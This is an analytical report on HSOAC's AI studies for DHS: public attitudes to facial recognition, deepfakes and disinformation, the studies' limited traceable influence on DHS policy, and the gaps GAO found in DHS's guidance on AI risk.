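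Stated attitudes may not match behavior, either. A traveler who opposes face scans in a survey may accept one to catch a flight. Counting refusals would not reliably measure opposition, because some travelers, including a US senator, have said they did not know the airport scans were optional. Average opinion is also a poor guide to backlash, because a determined minority may be enough to stop a program. In 2022, public outcry forced the Internal Revenue Service to shelve a plan to identify taxpayers by their faces.

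### What newer polls add

HSOAC and its sponsor planned an "enduring capability" for measuring public opinion, and the center expected follow-on work to begin soon after the first studies. No second survey appears to have come out. When RAND (2025) released a panel discussion on DHS's use of AI, it still listed the 2024 report as the related research.

Opinion has probably shifted since then. Morning Consult's *Americans Have Grown More Comfortable With Facial Recognition Tech* (2025) reports that people are more comfortable with the technology but still have doubts about the security of the data it captures. Many people also still worry about government surveillance. In a poll Rocco announced for Americans for Responsible Innovation, 76 percent said they were concerned that AI could enable unprecedented surveillance of citizens.

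The polling firm also asked about several uses of AI for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank. According to Morning Consult's *Bipartisan Public Demands Human Control of AI, Opposes Warrantless Surveillance* (2026), majorities were "very concerned" about every use, and 79 percent wanted a human to make the final decision before any use of lethal force.

People may be getting used to facial recognition on their phones while still objecting to some possible government uses. That would explain these results and agree with HSOAC's finding that support depends most on how the technology is used. But none of the newer polls repeats HSOAC's questions, and polls that ask whether people are "concerned" tend to find that many are. DHS would need to repeat its own survey to know whether support for a particular use had changed.

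### How DHS adopts and buys AI

Boudreaux and colleagues wanted DHS to study public opinion while it develops and buys a technology, instead of assessing the impact afterward. Boudreaux (2023) urged the same approach on Congress in *Ensuring That Government Use of Technology Serves the Public*. Boudreaux and colleagues also advised DHS to prefer government data, such as criminal records, because respondents were less willing to support AI that draws on social media or commercially available data. This advice is about public acceptance, and government records can contain errors too, so a buyer would still have to test whether a system works.

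HSOAC has published little about how DHS buys AI, tests it or trains staff to use it. Its list of about two dozen public products for fiscal 2023 includes no study of these subjects, though the center may have done such work for DHS without publishing it. RAND staff published a short commentary in June 2023 on how the government should buy AI tools, in which they noted that no coherent federal policy existed.

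The closest HSOAC study covers new technology in general. Wilson, Anderson and colleagues (2024), in *Development and Adoption of Emerging Technologies*, adapted a brainstorming exercise called the Cover Story Game, in which people imagine a future success as a magazine cover story and work out how it came about. They described three goals for DHS to reach by 2030:

- DHS offices coordinate their research and development.
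- A technology built for one mission can serve others.
- The department's culture helps its agencies adopt what researchers develop.

For each goal, the authors discuss ways to make progress and obstacles DHS might face. The first goal addresses the risk of overlapping research that GAO identified. The ideas came from brainstorming, and only experience with actual purchases can show which of them work.

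HSOAC has studied the adoption of other technologies more concretely. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) began a trial of body-worn cameras in December 2021. HSOAC researchers analyzed data from the cameras and watched agents use them in training and in the field. They found no problem serious enough to prevent wider use and made seven recommendations, including that ICE monitor more closely how the cameras affected the use of force, assaults on officers and complaints.

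The same design would work for facial recognition and would measure behavior, which the opinion survey could not. Researchers could record how often a system misidentified people from different groups, how often officers overruled it and how many travelers declined a scan.

HSOAC also evaluated a Coast Guard rule requiring high-risk port facilities to check workers' identity cards electronically against biometric data. The team estimated how many facilities the rule covered, modeled the risk at each type, weighed costs against benefits and considered a narrower rule for the most dangerous sites. A buyer of AI could do a similar analysis, especially to decide whether a tool is worth using everywhere or only where a failure would do the most damage.

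### Deepfakes and foreign disinformation

The opinion surveys dealt with the government's own AI, but foreign governments, criminals and political campaigns can also use AI to deceive the public with deepfakes. The primer *Artificial Intelligence, Deepfakes, and Disinformation* (Helmus, 2022) draws on published research and consultations with 12 experts. Todd Helmus is a RAND behavioral scientist who also worked on the 5G project, but RAND published the primer under its own name, so it should not count as HSOAC research.

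Helmus describes a common method of making deepfakes, the generative adversarial network. One program generates images while another tries to tell them from real ones. Each improves in response to the other until the fakes are hard to spot.

In 2021 a good deepfake video still took a lot of work. The makers of a series of fake Tom Cruise clips needed many hours of real footage, two months of training, two graphics processors costing at least $5,795 each and an actor who could imitate Cruise. They then checked the result frame by frame. Helmus reasonably counted this difficulty as a limit on misuse, but it no longer is one, because by late 2026 ordinary users can create realistic video with speech from a written description.

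Other kinds of fakery were already cheap in 2022. Propagandists used AI-generated faces as profile photos because a reverse image search can expose a stolen photo but finds no original for a generated one. Someone used such a face for "Katie Jones", a supposed Russia expert on LinkedIn whose contacts included a Trump administration official. Researchers at the security company FireEye trained GPT-2, an early language model, to imitate the divisive posts that Russia's troll farm wrote around the 2016 election.

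Helmus also warned that adversaries could flood the internet with generated text. Accounts that appeared to be state-sponsored had already filled the hashtag for Xinjiang, the Chinese region known for the repression of Uyghurs, with posts about cotton fields. A flood like this can succeed by burying the information people are looking for, even if it changes no one's mind. Tests of whether readers believe a fake story would not measure this effect.

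### What experiments say about elections

No deepfake disrupted the 2020 US election, though some commentators had expected one to. Simpler tricks worked well enough, as when someone slowed down a video of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, so that she seemed drunk. The video spread widely among people who already disliked her.

Early experiments on deepfakes were few, and their results were mixed. A 2021 review found only 21 studies that had tested the effects of deepfakes on real users. The studies Helmus describes measured different outcomes.

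| Researchers | Finding |
|---|---|
| Köbis and colleagues (2021) | People overrated their ability to spot deepfakes and were often fooled |
| Groh and colleagues (2022) | People often detected deepfakes better than machines did |
| Hwang, Ryu and Jeong (2021) | People found deepfake videos more vivid, persuasive and credible than fake articles |
| Wittenberg and colleagues (2021) | Fake video made people likelier than fake text to believe an event happened, but changed attitudes only slightly |
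| Barari, Lucas and Munger (2021) | Deepfakes were no better than text or audio at making people believe in invented scandals |
| Vaccari and Chadwick (2020) | Deepfakes left more people uncertain than deceived, and the uncertainty lowered trust in news on social media |

The first two findings are compatible, since people can outperform a weak detector and still make many mistakes. All the detection results are out of date, because the researchers tested older, cruder fakes.

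The study by Wittenberg and colleagues, with more than 7,000 participants, has probably aged better because it distinguished between believing that an event took place and changing one's opinion as a result, a distinction that better graphics do not remove. The researchers cautioned that deepfakes might persuade more people outside the laboratory. The study also provides little evidence about chatbots, which by late 2026 can argue with one person at length and answer each objection.

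Even an accurate detection test helps to estimate only what share of viewers believe a fake video, which is one of several figures needed to estimate the video's effect on an election. In an invented example, a million people vote and 10 percent of them see the video. If a quarter of those viewers believe it, and 4 percent of the believers switch from one candidate to the other, 1,000 votes change sides. That moves the margin by 2,000 votes, or 0.2 percentage points, which matters only in a very close race.

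Detection tests can also mislead because they usually contain far more fakes than everyday life does. A viewer might catch 80 percent of fakes and wrongly reject 10 percent of real videos. If half the videos in a test are fake, this viewer will be right about 89 percent of the time when calling a video fake. If only one video in 100 is fake, that figure falls to about 7 percent. A public that becomes more suspicious could therefore reject a great deal of genuine footage. This helps politicians who want to dismiss a real recording as fake, an advantage that researchers call the "liar's dividend".

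### Possible defenses

Helmus recommended wargames and intelligence collection on foreign deepfake programs, better detectors, media literacy training and tools for journalists. He also recommended wider use of provenance standards, which let people check where a video came from and how it was edited. He wanted DHS to support the development of effective training that can reach many people.

Hwang, Ryu and Jeong randomly assigned people to different courses and found that general media literacy lessons protected their attitudes against deepfakes at least as well as lessons about deepfakes. General lessons should also stay useful longer, because advice about strange eye movements or blurred edges goes out of date as the fakes improve.

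Some of the other proposals conflict. Helmus suggested that the government might keep its best detectors from the public, presumably because forgers could use them to refine their fakes. But he also wanted journalists to have high-quality detectors, and a tool that newsrooms around the world use would be hard to keep secret.

Relying on provenance records involves a similar trade-off. Helmus thought training might eventually have to teach people to mistrust video without a record of its origin. That would make anonymous fakes less effective, but it would also cast doubt on a genuine recording by a bystander whose phone did not support the provenance standard.

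## What the record shows about influence on DHS policy

Public documents contain almost no good evidence that HSOAC's AI work influenced DHS policy. Good evidence would be a policy text that cites a study or adopts its advice. Documents can also show that DHS or Congress asked for a study, or that officials heard its findings, but an agency can commission a study and ignore it. An agency can also follow a study's advice without saying so.

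| AI study | Who asked for it | Who heard about it | Known effect on policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public perceptions of AI | Science and Technology Directorate | The directorate's leaders; a House subcommittee heard related testimony | None, though DHS asked for a follow-on study |
| AI and critical infrastructure | DHS | No known briefing | None |
| Global catastrophic risk | Congress required an assessment; the directorate and FEMA asked HSOAC to help | DHS and FEMA staff advised the authors | None; HSOAC meant it to inform FEMA's response to the law |

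### Briefings and testimony

The public-perception team has the best record. According to RAND's *Homeland Security Operational Analysis Center 2022–2023 Annual Report* (2024), the researchers briefed the leaders of the Science and Technology Directorate, and DHS invited them to brief its working group on AI and machine learning. DHS also asked for a follow-on study, which suggests it found the first work useful. RAND is the only source for these claims, and it has an interest in showing that clients value its research.

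The annual report adds that Benjamin Boudreaux testified to a House subcommittee in June 2023 about the team's findings. This overstates what the written testimony covered, since it gives no survey results and cites an HSOAC paper from March 2022 on why public perception matters. RAND published the full survey report after the hearing, in March 2024.

Boudreaux made three recommendations, which he presented as his own views. He called for routine research on public opinion, and said the government should apply long-standing values such as privacy and nondiscrimination to new technology. He also said agencies should be precise about what each technology is for and where they will use it.

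The hearing was mostly about other subjects. *Using Cutting-Edge Technologies to Keep America Safe* (House Committee on Oversight and Accountability, 2023), the hearing transcript, lists three other witnesses, all executives of companies that sell drones, robots or facial recognition. Nancy Mace, who chaired the hearing, wanted agencies to get private-sector technology faster. Stephen Lynch asked Boudreaux how the United States could compete with China on AI while protecting privacy, and how to keep humans in control of weapons.

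One of the executives described an app that lets Border Patrol agents photograph migrants and match their faces against earlier records. More than 13,000 agents were using it and had enrolled over 750,000 people. DHS had therefore adopted facial recognition on a large scale before HSOAC published its findings on what Americans thought of it.

RAND's annual report mentions two more contacts with Congress about AI. Daniel Gerstein, who co-wrote the infrastructure report, answered questions from congressional staff about AI in biotechnology, export control and arms control. Jeff Alstott proposed six federal actions on AI and biosecurity to a Senate subcommittee in September 2023. RAND does not link either contact to a particular HSOAC study, so they are better evidence of RAND's access to Congress than of the center's influence.

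### The Coast Guard comparison

RAND claims much more influence for some of HSOAC's work on other subjects. The Coast Guard was buying a new class of ship, the offshore patrol cutter, and its leaders believed that crews disliked being assigned to ships that were not yet ready for operations. HSOAC researchers reviewed the literature, talked to experts, analyzed personnel data and proposed ten courses of action. According to RAND, the Coast Guard then introduced incentive pay for these crews and guaranteed them sea-duty points, which count toward promotion. RAND says the report also led directly to changes in the contract to build the ships.

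In another project, the Coast Guard asked HSOAC how it could work with Global Fishing Watch, a nonprofit that tracks fishing vessels. HSOAC presented its findings in January 2022, and by December the Coast Guard and Global Fishing Watch had signed an agreement to share data and technology. The Coast Guard was already interested in a partnership, so the study may have done more to shape the agreement than to cause it.

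These success stories come from RAND itself, but each includes a specific decision that an outsider could check. The annual report lists no such decision for the AI survey.

The difference may come more from the clients than from the quality of the research. The Coast Guard can change its crews' pay and choose its partners. The Science and Technology Directorate sponsors research but does not run airport checkpoints or patrol the border, so other parts of DHS would have to act on most of what the survey found. The Coast Guard also asked narrower questions, and a list of options for one class of ship is easier to act on than advice to engage the public.

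### DHS policies on AI in 2023 and 2024

DHS announced two internal policies in September 2023, one on buying and using AI and one on facial recognition. The facial recognition directive gave US citizens a right to opt out of some uses outside law enforcement. That month Hysen, the department's chief information officer, testified to the same subcommittee that had heard Boudreaux in June (*How are Federal Agencies Harnessing Artificial Intelligence?*, 2023).

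The directive is the most plausible case of influence, because HSOAC had been advising DHS on public concerns about facial recognition since at least 2022. But civil liberties groups, AI researchers and members of Congress from both parties had raised similar concerns, and the idea of an opt-out right could have come from any of them or from DHS's lawyers. HSOAC's private advice is not available to compare with the directive.

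President Biden's Executive Order 14110 followed in October 2023. It required the federal agencies responsible for each infrastructure sector to assess the risks of AI within 90 days and then every year. To help them, CISA issued a template and divided the risks into three categories, which GAO describes:

- attacks that use AI, such as automated scams that trick staff into revealing sensitive information
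- attacks on AI systems that support infrastructure
- failures in how people design or install AI

HSOAC's infrastructure report also covers hostile uses of AI, but RAND published it in April 2024, about four months after CISA issued its categories. CISA could have seen a draft, or it could equally have reached the same categories by itself, since they are fairly obvious.

DHS issued safety guidelines for infrastructure owners in April 2024. CISA led the work, and its director credited the agency's expertise, according to Industrial Cyber's *US DHS delivers safety and security guidelines to secure critical infrastructure*. GAO writes that DHS drew on CISA's analysis of the sector assessments and on existing government policy. Neither the director nor GAO mentions HSOAC in these explanations.

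The next major document, a November 2024 framework, set out who should do what to make AI in infrastructure safe. Security Today's *DHS Releases Framework for Safe, Secure Deployment of AI in Critical Infrastructure* (2024) attributes it to cloud companies, AI developers, infrastructure owners, civil society and public bodies, and describes the role of a DHS advisory board on AI safety. With so many contributors, even a close match with HSOAC's advice would not show where an idea came from.

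Congress also had many other advisers. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, was among the witnesses at the House Committee on Homeland Security's December 2023 hearing, *Considering DHS's and CISA's Role in Securing Artificial Intelligence*. The committee also held a hearing to collect private-sector views on AI.

None of this rules out uncredited help from HSOAC. But CISA has openly used the center's work on other subjects. The two produced school-safety tools together, and CISA posted one of them, a toolkit to encourage students to report threats, on its website. The lack of similar credit for AI is mild evidence that HSOAC had little part in these documents.

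### What changed in 2025 and 2026

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, ending its requirement for yearly AI assessments. DHS dismissed the members of its advisory committees the same month, including those on the AI safety board. The revocation did not automatically withdraw the guidelines or the framework, which gave infrastructure owners advice rather than rules. A 2021 law still requires agencies to assess the risks to their sectors, though it does not single out AI.

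In March 2025 another executive order began a review of infrastructure policy. DHS says the review has paused a 2024 presidential memorandum that made CISA the national coordinator for infrastructure security. *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House released in July 2025, called for DHS to lead a new center where infrastructure companies could share information about threats to AI security. The change of president explains these decisions better than any research finding.

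### After the catastrophic risk assessment

HSOAC's assessment came out ten months after DHS's own report to Congress on global catastrophic risk was due. It carries a notice that it does not necessarily reflect DHS policy, and Willis and colleagues expected it to inform FEMA's response to the law that asked DHS for an assessment. Because of that law, it is easy to assume that DHS published HSOAC's assessment, and The Honest Broker's *Global Existential Risks* (2024) describes it that way.

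DHS could have sent Congress the HSOAC report with a cover letter, or its own report based on HSOAC's. DHS does not appear to have published either, but agencies often send reports to Congress without publishing them, so it is unclear whether DHS met the requirement.

The law also requires planning, but with a weak timetable, set out in the U.S. Code:

1. DHS adds the strategy for civilians' basic needs, as an annex, to each federal disaster-response plan.
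2. FEMA leads an exercise to test the strategy within a year of adding the annex.
3. DHS reports to Congress within a year of the exercise.

The law sets no deadline for the annex, and if DHS never writes the annex, the exercise and the final report never become overdue. This is a serious flaw because the annex must cover an extreme case in which infrastructure is down, local governments barely function and the military cannot help.

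No annex written under the law appears to be public. According to Legis1, a site that covers Congress, a national exercise began in April 2026 to test how well federal, state and private bodies coordinate, but nothing connects the exercise to this law. In its national preparedness report, FEMA (2024) referred readers to other DHS and intelligence documents for information on threats. FEMA may have written that passage before HSOAC's assessment came out.

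The Congressional Research Service reported that the president set up a council in January 2025 to conduct a "full-scale review" of FEMA and dismissed the agency's outside advisers at about the same time. The council approved its final report in May 2026. An agency under such a review might well put off a plan with no deadline, although no official appears to have given that as a reason.

### The gap in DHS's guidance on AI risk

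GAO's December 2024 report gives the clearest picture of a problem that HSOAC might have helped with. Its auditors checked all 17 assessments that agencies had submitted under the 2023 order against six criteria.

| What an assessment should do | Result |
|---|---|
| Explain its method | 15 did so fully, 2 partly |
| Identify uses of AI | All 17 did so fully |
| Identify risks, including their likelihood | 16 did so partly, 1 not at all |
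| Measure the level of risk | None did so fully |
| Identify ways to reduce risk | 16 did so fully, 1 not at all |
| Match those measures to particular risks | 7 did so partly, 10 not at all |

The level of risk depends on both how likely an event is and how much harm it would do. Only one assessment covered likelihood. Agencies told GAO that 90 days was too short and that they had little data on how their sectors used AI. GAO also blamed DHS because its original guidance had not asked agencies to assess likelihood or level of risk, or to match remedies to risks. CISA improved the template in August 2024, but it still did not fully address likelihood.

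GAO recommended that DHS fix the guidance quickly and share it with every agency responsible for a sector. DHS agreed and promised new guidance by March 31, 2025. Even if DHS met that deadline, the guidance would come two months after the second round of assessments was due in January.

As of February 2026 the recommendation was still open, and DHS had moved its target date to March 31, 2027, two years after the original. DHS told GAO that it was waiting for the review of infrastructure policy. It expected final guidance from that review in June 2026 but said agencies would then need more time to plan. The review may justify delaying new instructions to other agencies, but it does not explain why DHS could not at least have drafted a section on likelihood.

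### Whether HSOAC's methods could have helped

HSOAC could have helped most with matching remedies to risks. For example, Willis and colleagues list ways to avoid the danger a solar storm poses to the power grid, protect equipment, limit the damage and recover. An agency could list similar measures for an AI system that controls a water plant without first calculating a probability. It would need some idea of likelihood only to decide which measures to pay for first.

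The center has also done similar work for CISA on climate change. It assessed how climate change could disrupt 27 national critical functions and found that water supply and public safety could face moderate disruption by 2030. A rating like this might suit AI, since CISA's 2024 template accepts rankings as well as percentages. But a forecast of disruption from AI would be less reliable, because climate researchers have long records and physical models.

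Likelihood is harder, because GAO wanted the kind of estimate that the catastrophic risk team had chosen not to focus on. A hypothetical example shows why both positions are reasonable. Suppose a utility faces a minor AI fault that would cost $2 million and has a 10 percent chance of happening each year, for an expected annual loss of $200,000. It also faces an AI-assisted attack that would cost $500 million. The attack is the bigger problem if its chance is 1 percent a year, because the expected annual loss is then $5 million, but at 0.01 percent that loss is only $50,000 and the fault is the bigger problem.

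The utility's priorities depend on likelihood, so it is sensible to estimate it, using a range with reasons rather than a single guess that would hide this uncertainty. HSOAC's judgments of how soon attackers could use a technology would help set that range, though they would not show how many attackers would try or how often they would succeed. DHS could also have collected expert forecasts for narrow, short-term questions.

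HSOAC could therefore have filled part of the gap and improved the rest. There is no public sign that DHS asked it to.
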